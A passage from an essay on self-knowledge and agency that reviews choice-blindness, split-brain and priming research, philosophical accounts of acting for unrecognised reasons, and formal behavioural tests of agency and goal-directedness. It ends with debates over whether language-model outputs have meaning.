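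A philosopher who commented on Newell and Shanks in the same journal thinks the experiment was bound to make people look bad at explaining their choices. The pairs were equally good, so any reason a shopper gave for preferring one would be false. Such cases are therefore a poor test of introspection. It might work well when people do have reasons, but this is hard to test, because the experimenter would need to know independently what the reasons were.

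Studies of expert judgement come close to meeting that condition. Clare Harries and colleagues, whose work Newell and Shanks review, asked doctors whether they would prescribe a drug to each of 130 imaginary patients, and calculated from the answers how much weight each doctor gave to blood pressure, age and eleven other factors. Ten months later they showed each doctor twelve bar charts of weights, including the doctor's own, and asked which three were closest to how he or she prescribed. The doctors included their own chart 48 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. In an older study of thirteen stockbrokers, the correlation between the weights they claimed to use and the weights implied by their choices was only 0.34. People do better when asked sooner. David Lagnado and colleagues had people rate their reliance on each clue every time they made a prediction, and the ratings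 closely tracked the clues' actual influence.

So people have some insight into their own choices, but it is far from complete. Newell and Shanks go further and argue that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they review. In reply, Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, accept the call for better methods but not the scepticism about unconscious processes. Their position is reasonable, since a weak test of awareness can't settle whether an influence was conscious. Baumeister, Vohs and Masicampo, also replying to Newell and Shanks, suspect that conscious and unconscious processes combine to produce nearly everything people do. They found many experiments in which a conscious thought changed behaviour, but they consider it unsettled whether choosing is conscious.

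### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to detect false explanations people give for their choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

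Participants noticed the swap at the time on only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. Counting what they said in interviews afterwards raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. Swaps were no easier to notice when the two faces looked less alike. Most participants explained the choice they hadn't made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so they can't have been describing their original choice. Others gave their original reason even though it didn't fit the face in front of them, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice choice blindness.

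The effect also occurs when the options taste or smell different. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the containers, and asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

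But people can notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with colour photographs, eight swaps per person and five seconds to look at each result. The 41 participants mentioned about 56 per cent of the swaps. After the experimenters revealed the trick, participants picked out 84 per cent of the swaps from a sheet of all the pairs, and rarely picked a pair that hadn't been swapped. Their pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they said anything. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the procedure. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them.

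If those people knew that the picture wasn't their choice, they were cooperating, not deceived about themselves. This is less clearly true of the original experiment. Johansson's team also questioned people afterwards and let those who said they had noticed something point out the suspect photographs, yet the total detection rate stayed at 26 per cent. A live card trick is more persuasive than a computer, and Grassi's team tested everyone's memory, not only that of people who admitted to suspicions. Seeing a sheet of pictures may also help people work out afterwards what they hadn't realised at the time, and people's pupils can respond to something unexpected without their knowing why. The safest conclusion is that choice blindness is real but rarer than the early figures suggest.

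Choice blindness is also shallower, in that a person can defend a judgement she never made and still remember her original one. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) reports an experiment in which people's ratings of how sympathetic a face looked were altered by three points out of ten. People missed nearly 41 per cent of the changes, but when asked a little later to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one only 3 per cent of the time.

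### Patients with divided brains

The most striking mistaken explanations come from people who had surgery for severe epilepsy that cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak.

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient known as P.S. two pictures at once. His left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. He then pointed to two pictures in a row of others, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which was doing the talking, hadn't seen the snow, so it can't have known why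 his left hand picked the shovel. When Gazzaniga's team flashed the word "walk" to the right hemisphere of another such patient, he got up and said he was going to fetch a Coke. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up a coherent story about whatever the person does.

Here the researchers know what caused the action, so it is hard to object that they asked about the wrong thing, as one can with the study of shoppers. But the evidence comes from a handful of patients with a long history of epilepsy, and P.S. was unusual because his right hemisphere understood a good deal of language. When speech is disconnected from half the brain, a patient's explanations may also rest on far less information than those of someone with an intact brain.

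Later work has challenged the standard account that the operation leaves two separate minds in one head. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate whether and where something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, equally well in words or with either hand, but couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto's team concluded that the operation had divided their perception but not their consciousness. Gazzaniga and his collaborators replied that each hemisphere has some control over both sides of the body and can pick up cues from what the other does, so good answers don't prove that there is a single mind.

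P.S. gave a false explanation whether he had one mind or two, so the shovel example doesn't depend on who is right. Picking the shovel was a sensible response to a picture of snow, though he couldn't give that reason. That choice shouldn't have happened if the interpreter were the chooser.

### Influences that did not replicate

In the 1990s and 2000s, many psychologists drew the more sweeping conclusion that cues we don't notice steer much of what we do. John Bargh and colleagues reported in 1996 that students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age walked more slowly down the corridor afterwards. In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed people with infrared sensors and found no such effect. When they repeated the study, people walked more slowly only if the experimenters had been led to expect it. In another famous study, people who had spent a few minutes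 thinking about professors scored 13 percentage points higher on general-knowledge questions than people who had thought about football hooligans. When 23 laboratories repeated the experiment, in a project published in 2018, the difference was 0.14 points.

Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed in 2006 that we make better complex decisions when we stop thinking about them. In one experiment, 60 per cent of people chose the best of several cars after a distracting task, compared with 25 per cent of those who had deliberated. Newell and Shanks point out that distracted people must also choose better than people who decide immediately, since otherwise the result may only mean that deliberating under poor conditions makes choices worse. Few experiments had shown both results, and a large replication in 2015 found no advantage for distraction.

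These failures remove much of the evidence that unnoticed cues govern everyday conduct. Most of the evidence about how people explain their choices still stands, because a person can misdescribe her reasons even if unnoticed words don't make her walk slowly. People sometimes give sincere, fluent explanations that are false, especially when the real cause is hard to notice or when someone has misled them about what they chose. Nobody knows how often this happens outside the laboratory.

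### Why it feels as if someone inside decides

If people partly infer why they acted, the same may be true of their knowledge that they acted at all. Daniel Wegner argued for this in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). He proposed that we feel we willed an action when we think of it just before it happens, the thought matches the action, and nothing else seems to have caused it.

In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, a participant and an accomplice both rested their fingers on a board attached to a computer mouse and moved a cursor over a picture of many small objects. Every so often they stopped, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how far he or she had intended the stop. On some rounds the accomplice secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. Participants gave ratings of about 60 when they heard the word "swan" through headphones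 one to five seconds before the stop, and about 45 when they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after.

A well-timed thought therefore made people feel more responsible for something they hadn't done. But ratings near the middle of the scale suggest that they were unsure, as anyone might be with two people's hands on the same board. The result also doesn't show that the feeling is usually wrong. A doctor who infers measles from spots could be fooled by fake spots and still be right about most patients. Wegner's experiment is evidence about how we come to feel that we acted, but it doesn't settle whether our intentions cause what we do.

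Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and the neuroscience of motivation, has proposed an explanation of why the feeling takes the form of an inner person. His explanation is a theory, not an experimental result. He starts from the idea that the cortex is always building models to predict what will happen next. A child finds people and animals hard to predict in detail but easier to predict in outline. For example, she can't predict exactly how her father's hand will move, but she can predict that he will drink his coffee. Her brain therefore models him as a source of surprises that wants certain things.

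Then the child's brain models itself. An attractive idea comes up, and her brain searches for ways to achieve it and arrives at a plan she couldn't have foreseen. Her brain explains this in the same way because it fits the same pattern, so it infers something inside her that wants and decides. Byrnes calls this the "Active Self" and argues that nothing in the brain corresponds to it. People credit it with their deliberate actions but not their reflexes, and cravings they disown feel like intrusions on it, although the same brain produces all of these.

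If Byrnes is right, his theory explains why the first premise of the absent-chooser argument is so appealing. Most of us have a model of ourselves that contains a chooser, so when someone describes a system entirely as mechanism, the chooser seems to be missing. Byrnes thinks this is one source of the claim that AI can't do what people do because it is "just math". But explaining where a belief comes from doesn't make it false. The Active Self might be a crude way of representing something real, namely that the whole person wants things and decides, much as a dot on a map represents a real city. If the theory is correct, though, the feeling of having an inner chooser isn't good evidence for a separate part that wants and decides.

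### Acting well for reasons one does not recognise

Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) uses Mark Twain's character Huckleberry Finn to argue that people can act for reasons they don't know they have. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, but he believes this is stealing from Jim's owner and resolves to turn Jim in. When two men come looking for runaways, Huck finds that he can't do it and lies to them. Afterwards he thinks he has been weak and wicked.

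Arpaly argues that Huck lies for a good moral reason and deserves credit for it, though one could also read the lie as a failure of nerve, like that of Davidson's climber. On her reading, Huck lies because his time with Jim on the raft has led him to see Jim as a person much like himself, with fears, hopes and a family. He is responding to exactly the facts that make it right to protect Jim, although he would never describe it in those terms, and his own opinion of what he did is mistaken.

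Other philosophers give reflection a larger role. Christine Korsgaard holds that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, and that we make an action our own by endorsing the principle behind it. Frankfurt and Velleman, in different ways, also doubt that an action is fully a person's own when his motives bypass his point of view. Huck doesn't endorse his lie, so on these views it is not fully his.

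But Huck did endorse turning Jim in. If endorsement makes an action one's own, his planned betrayal would have been more fully his than the rescue. Korsgaard's defenders can accept this, or say that his endorsement was only a prejudice he had absorbed from others and wouldn't have survived honest reflection. The second reply is attractive, but it relies on what Huck would have thought, not what he did think, and so gives up the claim that he must consciously endorse an action for it to be his. Either way, these philosophers need not deny that he acted. He lied to protect Jim and believed the lie would work, so he had intentional agency even if he lacked reflective agency.

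John Doris starts from the experiments rather than from fiction. In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), he considers causes that a person wouldn't accept as reasons if she knew about them. A voter who picks a candidate because the name comes first on the ballot is presumably an example. Doris calls such causes defeaters, and he sees that they lead to a sceptical argument:

1. If a defeater caused what someone did, she was not exercising agency.
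2. For any particular action, we can seldom rule out that a defeater caused it.
3. Therefore we can seldom be justified in saying that someone exercised agency.

Doris thinks this argument seriously threatens the view that agency requires accurate reflection on one's own motives, so he drops that requirement. On his account, people exercise agency when their actions express their values. They can do this while knowing very little about themselves, largely by talking to one another. For example, a nurse might say that she took up the work to help people, when in fact she drifted into it because a friend had applied. Having said this and heard others take it seriously, she may stay late with a frightened patient because someone who wants to help would do that. Her story about the past is false, but it now helps to organise her behaviour.

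Many priming studies have failed to replicate, which weakens the second premise because there is less reason to suspect a hidden cause behind every action. This doesn't harm Doris's own account, since he argues only that agency would survive a great deal of self-ignorance. A harder question for him is how to tell what someone values when her reports are unreliable. He has to look at what she does over a long period, but some patterns of behavior express habit or fear rather than her values.

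The stockings are a useful test for the simpler question of whether someone acts at all. The woman in the shop wanted to answer the interviewer, believed that pointing would do it, and pointed. Position, or the order in which she looked, settled only which of four identical pairs she pointed to, much as a random fluctuation may have settled when Libet's participants moved. If the right-hand pair had a large hole in it, and she noticed the hole and chose another pair, her choice would depend on what she believed and wanted, even if she then gave a silly explanation. If she still chose the right-hand pair, and kept choosing it when money was at stake or when someone had asked her to choose the left, we would have reason to doubt that she was choosing stockings at all. Asking her why wouldn't reveal the difference, because she might give the same confident answer in both cases.

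## Formal tests that infer agency from behaviour

People often misreport why they acted, and many systems can't report anything. Several groups of computer scientists have therefore looked for mathematical tests of agency based on what a system does. Most of these groups start from Dennett's idea that we should treat something as an agent if doing so helps us predict it, and they try to measure how much it helps.

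### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. As a device, it follows a rule that takes inputs to outputs. As an agent, it does what best achieves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Each description gives a probability to the behaviour we have seen, and Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with what we thought beforehand:

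odds after = odds before × P(behaviour if agent) / P(behaviour if device).

Suppose a triangle on a screen can move up, down, left or right, and a balloon is far to its right. The triangle moves right ten times. Each of these moves might have a probability of 0.8 if the triangle is an agent that wants the balloon, but 0.25 if it is a device that moves at random. Each move is therefore 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 times as likely if the triangle is an agent, and all ten together are 3.2¹⁰, or about 112,600, times as likely. Even if we initially thought a device was a hundred times more likely than an agent, the odds are now about 1,100 to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

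But so far we have considered only random devices. Suppose we also include devices that always move right, and transfer to them one hundredth of the initial confidence we had given to random devices.

| Hypothesis | Weight before | Probability of the ten moves | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that wants the balloon | 1 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Device that moves at random | 99 | 0.00000095 | 0.00009 |
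| Device that always moves right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The odds are now about 9 to 1 that the triangle is a device. The agent hypothesis predicts the moves as well as before, but the device hypothesis is now the better explanation.

Some device will always fit perfectly, because a device could simply follow a list of ten moves, and one such list matches whatever happened. But there are 4¹⁰ lists, more than a million. If they share their weight equally, the one that fits gets less than a millionth of it, and the lists together do no better than the random device. "Always move right" does better because it is a simple rule that we could have thought of in advance. Orseau and colleagues consider, as one option, giving each device a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest program, so that every extra bit halves the weight.

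If any program can be a device, one device works out what an agent with a certain goal would do, and then does it. Its description is longer than the agent's by only a fixed amount, so the agent hypothesis can never be more probable than the device hypothesis by more than a fixed factor, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues lessen this problem by also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

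The experiments tested whether a triangle moving on a grid with four balloons was an agent or a device, where devices react only to their last move and the square in front of them. The test treated the two as equally likely at the start. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than a hundred million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. The test also classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

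In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Models of a device predicted this path better than models of an agent with one fixed goal, but models of an agent that could change its goal predicted it far better still. So the verdict also depends on which kinds of agent we consider. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

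### Changing what an action does

Putting the balloon on the left would distinguish the balloon-seeker from the device that always moves right. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on experiments like this to define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

One of their objections to Orseau's method is that a test based only on what a system actually does might mistake an object for an agent. They give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for stopping the water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

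Their example of an agent is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle, and there is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. Heading left now gives it a 0.70 chance of the cheese. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had time to learn about the ice will start heading left, although the cheese is still usually on the right.

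Two further experiments show what the mouse's goal is. If we give it cheese wherever it ends up, it should stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. If we carry it to a square regardless of which way it heads, it should stop adjusting to where the cheese is, because its choice no longer affects where it ends up. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure that changes one part of a system at a time and records what responds. They prove that the procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals, but the proof relies on strong assumptions, including that every agent does whatever is best for its goals after each change.

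We could watch a thermostat through any number of ordinary winters without learning how it differs from a person who wants a warm room, because it turns on the heater whenever the room is cold, much as the person would. To see the difference, we have to intervene. Suppose an engineer connects the switch to a cooler instead of the heater. The person would soon learn to leave the switch off, but the thermostat would keep it on, and the room would get colder.

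By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say something similar about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. If the actions had different effects, training would produce a program that behaved differently. Once training ends, though, the program generally can't adapt by itself, so they count the training process as an agent but usually not the trained program.

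Including the designers tells us little about the thermostat, since they were already agents. A program with fixed parameters may still act differently without further training if it receives information about a change and can use it, just as a person who hears that a road is closed can take another route. A fair test of a trained system therefore has to give it a chance to find out what has changed.

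The definition also fits the lesson of Davidson's nervous climber, that what matters is whether an action would have been different if something else had served the agent's goal. The definition does not require a part of the mouse that chooses, and we can run all the experiments without looking inside it.

### How strongly behaviour points to a goal

Kenton's test gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

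To calculate it, we need to know what pursuing the goal would look like. MacDermott and colleagues assume that the system is as random as it can be, given how well it does at the goal, so that they don't build in any other assumptions about it. For a single decision, this means that the probability of option d is

P(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / (sum of exp(β × U) over all the options),

where U(d) is how much the option is expected to achieve, and β measures how reliably the system picks better options. This is the softmax formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with expected success in place of the scores. The measure is then

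MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log P(d) − log(1/n))].

Here n is the number of options at each decision, Σ sums over the decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. We choose the β that best predicts that behaviour, because a system can have a goal and pursue it badly.

Suppose cheese is equally often on the left and the right, and a mouse that can see it goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best β gives those moves a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score.

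| What the mouse does | MEG for getting cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 |
| Goes away from it 80% of the time | 0.19 |

If the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that always goes right would score 0.69, the same as a mouse that looks for the cheese. So the score's reliability depends on the range of situations in which we observe the system. A thermostat with a working heater would also get the top score for keeping a room at the right temperature, although it fails Kenton's test. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and suggest that calculating MEG after interventions might help separate real goals from apparent ones.

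The score measures evidence for goal-directedness, which is stronger when a goal is harder to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid, where a program had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. The best possible program scored 37.8 for pursuing the goal when one square counted as the goal, but only 18.9 when four squares along each edge counted, because many more ways of moving would have done well.

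The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. We have to measure how goal-directed it is towards some effect of the text, such as whether a user changes her mind. If we don't think of the right outcome, a system with a strong goal may get a low score.

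### Why behaviour can't settle what someone wants

In the last row of the table, a mouse that usually goes away from cheese scores as high as one that usually goes towards it. This is a deeper problem because the score doesn't show whether the first mouse dislikes cheese or likes it but is reliably wrong about how to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the person wants.

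Suppose a man arrives at the station every morning one minute after his train leaves. When the timetable changes, he leaves home at a different time and is still one minute late.

| What he wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| To catch the train | He always thinks the walk is shorter than it is |
| To miss the train | He plans perfectly |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed rule that makes him a minute late |

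Changing the timetable again won't help us work out whether the man wants to catch the train, because all three descriptions of him already agree about what he would do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even if we knew how a person would act in every situation, we still couldn't work out what that person wants from behaviour alone. Kenton's experiments could therefore show that the man's behaviour depends on the train, but they could show that he wants to catch it only if we assume that he plans well.

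Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If we have the shortest pair of planner and reward function that fits someone's behaviour, we can compute the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code turn this into a pair in which the person wants nothing and the planner simply outputs that behaviour, so this absurd explanation is never much longer than the best one. A few lines of code can also reverse both the original planner and the original reward function. The resulting pair describes a person who wants the opposite things and is reliably wrong about how to get them.

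Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without claiming to prove it, that the explanation we would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones because it has to include a great deal about human irrationality. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want has to separate all such effects from their real preferences.

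In practice, we often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, which we can't have learned from behaviour alone. The formal tests of agency need such assumptions too. Orseau's agents pick the best move except when they make random errors, MacDermott's pick better options more often, and Kenton's always adapt in the best way. These are sensible starting points, but none fits someone whose errors are systematic.

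This limit applies to people as well as machines, so it is no reason to deny that machines in particular have goals. But it is probably a greater obstacle with machines, because we have a fair idea of which mistakes a tired commuter makes but know much less about those of an unfamiliar program.

### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that whether a system is an agent depends on choices that the observer makes. They start from four conditions that they take largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and others, and argue that each of them requires such a choice:

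1. **A boundary.** An agent is separate from its surroundings, but we can often draw the line in several places. When a person uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the agent or not. With a neural network, we can include the random number generator or only the last few layers.
2. **A source of action.** An agent's actions come from the agent. Whether they seem to depends on which variables we include when we describe what causes what.
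3. **A goal.** We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. To exclude trivial goals like this, we need a rule about which goals count.
4. **Adaptation.** A program that follows a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, so in one sense it adapts. In another it doesn't, because the same input always produces the same output.

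They say their argument is philosophical and that they haven't given a formal proof. But Kenton's method clearly illustrates what they have in mind. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" picks the action that the critic rates highest. If we include both in our description, Kenton's method finds two agents with different goals. The actor tries to do what the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward correctly. If we leave out the critic's estimates, the method finds one agent that tries to get reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

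This makes it hard to ask whether a system "really" contains a chooser without saying how finely we are describing it. Similarly, whether the random draw in a language model is part of how the system produces its answer depends on where we set the system's boundary. It is part of the process if the system is the whole program, but if we count only the network, the draw is something that happens to the network's output.

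Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose the platform as our frame, the speed is a matter of fact. Some frames are also more useful than others. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose between frames by how well they help us predict and explain a system, as Dennett would. If a system keeps adapting to new obstacles wherever we might reasonably draw its boundary, being able to draw an unreasonable one is no reason to doubt that the system is an agent.

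### What an agent that can do many things must know

We can also infer something about what is inside a system from its behaviour. Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that is good enough at achieving a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, which gives the probability of each possible next state of its environment, given the current state and the agent's action.

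The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that don't change. The theorem also assumes that we can set the agent's goals, including long sequences of steps and goals of the form "do either this or that". For every such goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success must come within a fixed proportion of the best possible chance.

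The proof works by offering the agent bets and seeing which ones it takes. Suppose we want to know how likely a robot is to slip on a patch of ice. We give it the following goal, for some number k:

- *either* press the left button, then cross the ice ten times and slip at most k times,
- *or* press the right button, then cross the ice ten times and slip more than k times.

The robot will press the button that gives it the better chance of success. Suppose it slips with probability 0.7. When k is 6, its chance of slipping more than k times is 0.65, so it presses the right button. When k is 7, the chance falls to 0.38, so it presses the left button. By varying k and seeing where the robot switches, we can learn that it slips about seven times in ten without watching it cross the ice.

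Even if the robot is only guaranteed to achieve 80 per cent of the best possible chance of success, it must still switch at the same point, because 0.38 is less than 80 per cent of the 0.62 it would get from the left button. With a hundred crossings instead of ten, we could estimate the probability more precisely. If we repeat this for every state, action and next state, we get a complete model of the environment from the robot's choices alone. The robot's behaviour must therefore contain that information, and so must the internal states that produce it.

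Richens and Tom Everitt had used a similar method in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They mixed two changes to an environment in different proportions and looked for the proportion at which the agent's best decision switched. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the later theorem to agents that can see only part of their environment.

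Long goals are important to the proof because an agent that only ever has to choose the best next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but may not need to know how likely. So the theorem doesn't show that everything that pursues a goal has a world model. A thermostat, for example, pursues at most one goal and needs no information about how heaters work.

The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent stores its model. A vast table like Block's, which lists the right action for every goal and situation, would satisfy it too. We could calculate the probability of slipping from the table's entries, but no entry would function as a belief about the ice. To find out whether a system has such a belief, we would have to look inside it and see what happens when we change it.

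Even when a system has such a belief, the belief is not a chooser. The robot's model gives the chance of slipping but doesn't favour slipping or staying upright. If we reverse the robot's goal, it will press the other button using the same model. Its action depends on the model and the goal together, and the theorem doesn't require a separate part that consults both and decides.

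## Goals attributed to AI systems from what they do

Formal tests compare a system's behaviour with what we would expect if it had a certain goal. People often see an agent without making this comparison. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a box with a flap for a door, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one, who described moving shapes, wrote about living things, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from one another.

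*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanations of this habit. One is that seeing too many agents was safer for our ancestors than seeing too few, because mistaking a predator for a bush is much more dangerous than the reverse. Language triggers the habit especially easily, since until recently almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. In a survey published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that about two thirds of 300 American adults credited ChatGPT with at least some conscious experience, though that is different from agency.

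People's habit of seeing agents where there are none makes the impression of talking to an agent weak evidence of one. The habit doesn't show that chatbots have no goals, since people also see agents where they do exist. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that the impression soon fades with Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist but lasts through long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. Both points seem right, and we need arguments that don't rely on the impression.

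### Names for new things

One such argument starts from the view that language models are more like libraries or photocopiers than like speakers. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to him because its words inherit their meaning from the author, even though the photocopier means nothing by them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that new sentences can inherit meaning too. If a simple program swaps one name for another and prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful.

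New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. It produced "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre in this answer.
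2. The name didn't inherit this reference from the training text, where nobody used it for him.
3. On the standard theory, a new name refers to someone because whoever introduced it intended it to.
4. The model introduced the name, so we have some reason to think that it has intentions.

Perhaps a human supplied the intention instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rated answers during post-training, the developers, the user and the reader. They think that a model without post-training could also coin names, and that a model built only to measure how probable sentences are could do so whatever its developers intended. They also think that if a random process generated the user's request, the model's answer would still seem to refer to Robespierre, though no user intended anything. They find the appeal to readers the most promising, but it risks giving meaning to any marks that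 someone can read, including a sentence formed by wind in sand.

The argument relies heavily on the case of the random request, because in the real experiment a user wanted the new name to stand for a historical figure. It is less obvious that "Marion Starlight" would refer to anyone if nobody had asked for it. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the reply that such names only seem to refer, and they claim only "some evidence" that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

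Lederman and Mahowald think the evidence is strongest if Dennett is right about what beliefs are. A model told that Lu is a professor of French history will say that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. Anyone can predict these answers by supposing that the model believes what it was told, whereas an explanation based on its parameters would be correct but nearly useless for prediction. This defence depends on the model's answers being consistent. Lederman and Mahowald accept that a model that contradicted itself about everything would have no beliefs at all.

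### Whether the model means anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) agree that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning, but they deny that models have intentions of the right kind. They conclude that the models' output means nothing.

Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." What she said seems false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a language model printed the same sentence, nothing would determine which kind of bat it was about. We read a meaning into the output, much as we might into an ant's trail that happened to spell out words.

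They deny that models have such intentions partly because a model converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only at the start. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that each layer of the network then updates the numbers for a word based on the words before it. "Bat" can therefore end up with different numbers after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket, though this doesn't prove that the model means the animal in the first case.

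Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject Lederman and Mahowald's view that a model's sentences can inherit meaning from the training text. On that view, they inherit it because the model responds to whether the text is intelligible, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings. If the community's text had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on it would plausibly end up with the same parameters and produce the same output. They conclude that models respond to those patterns and not to intelligibility. But meanings probably couldn't change so much and leave the patterns in place. People write that bats come out at dusk because bats do, and the other community would have to write about something else that fit all the same patterns.

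Hattiangadi and Schoubye show at most that models lack the intentions needed to mean something by their words. A fox raiding a dustbin has a goal without meaning anything by what it does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also allow that if models have any intentions, these are intentions to predict the next token.

### A player of one game

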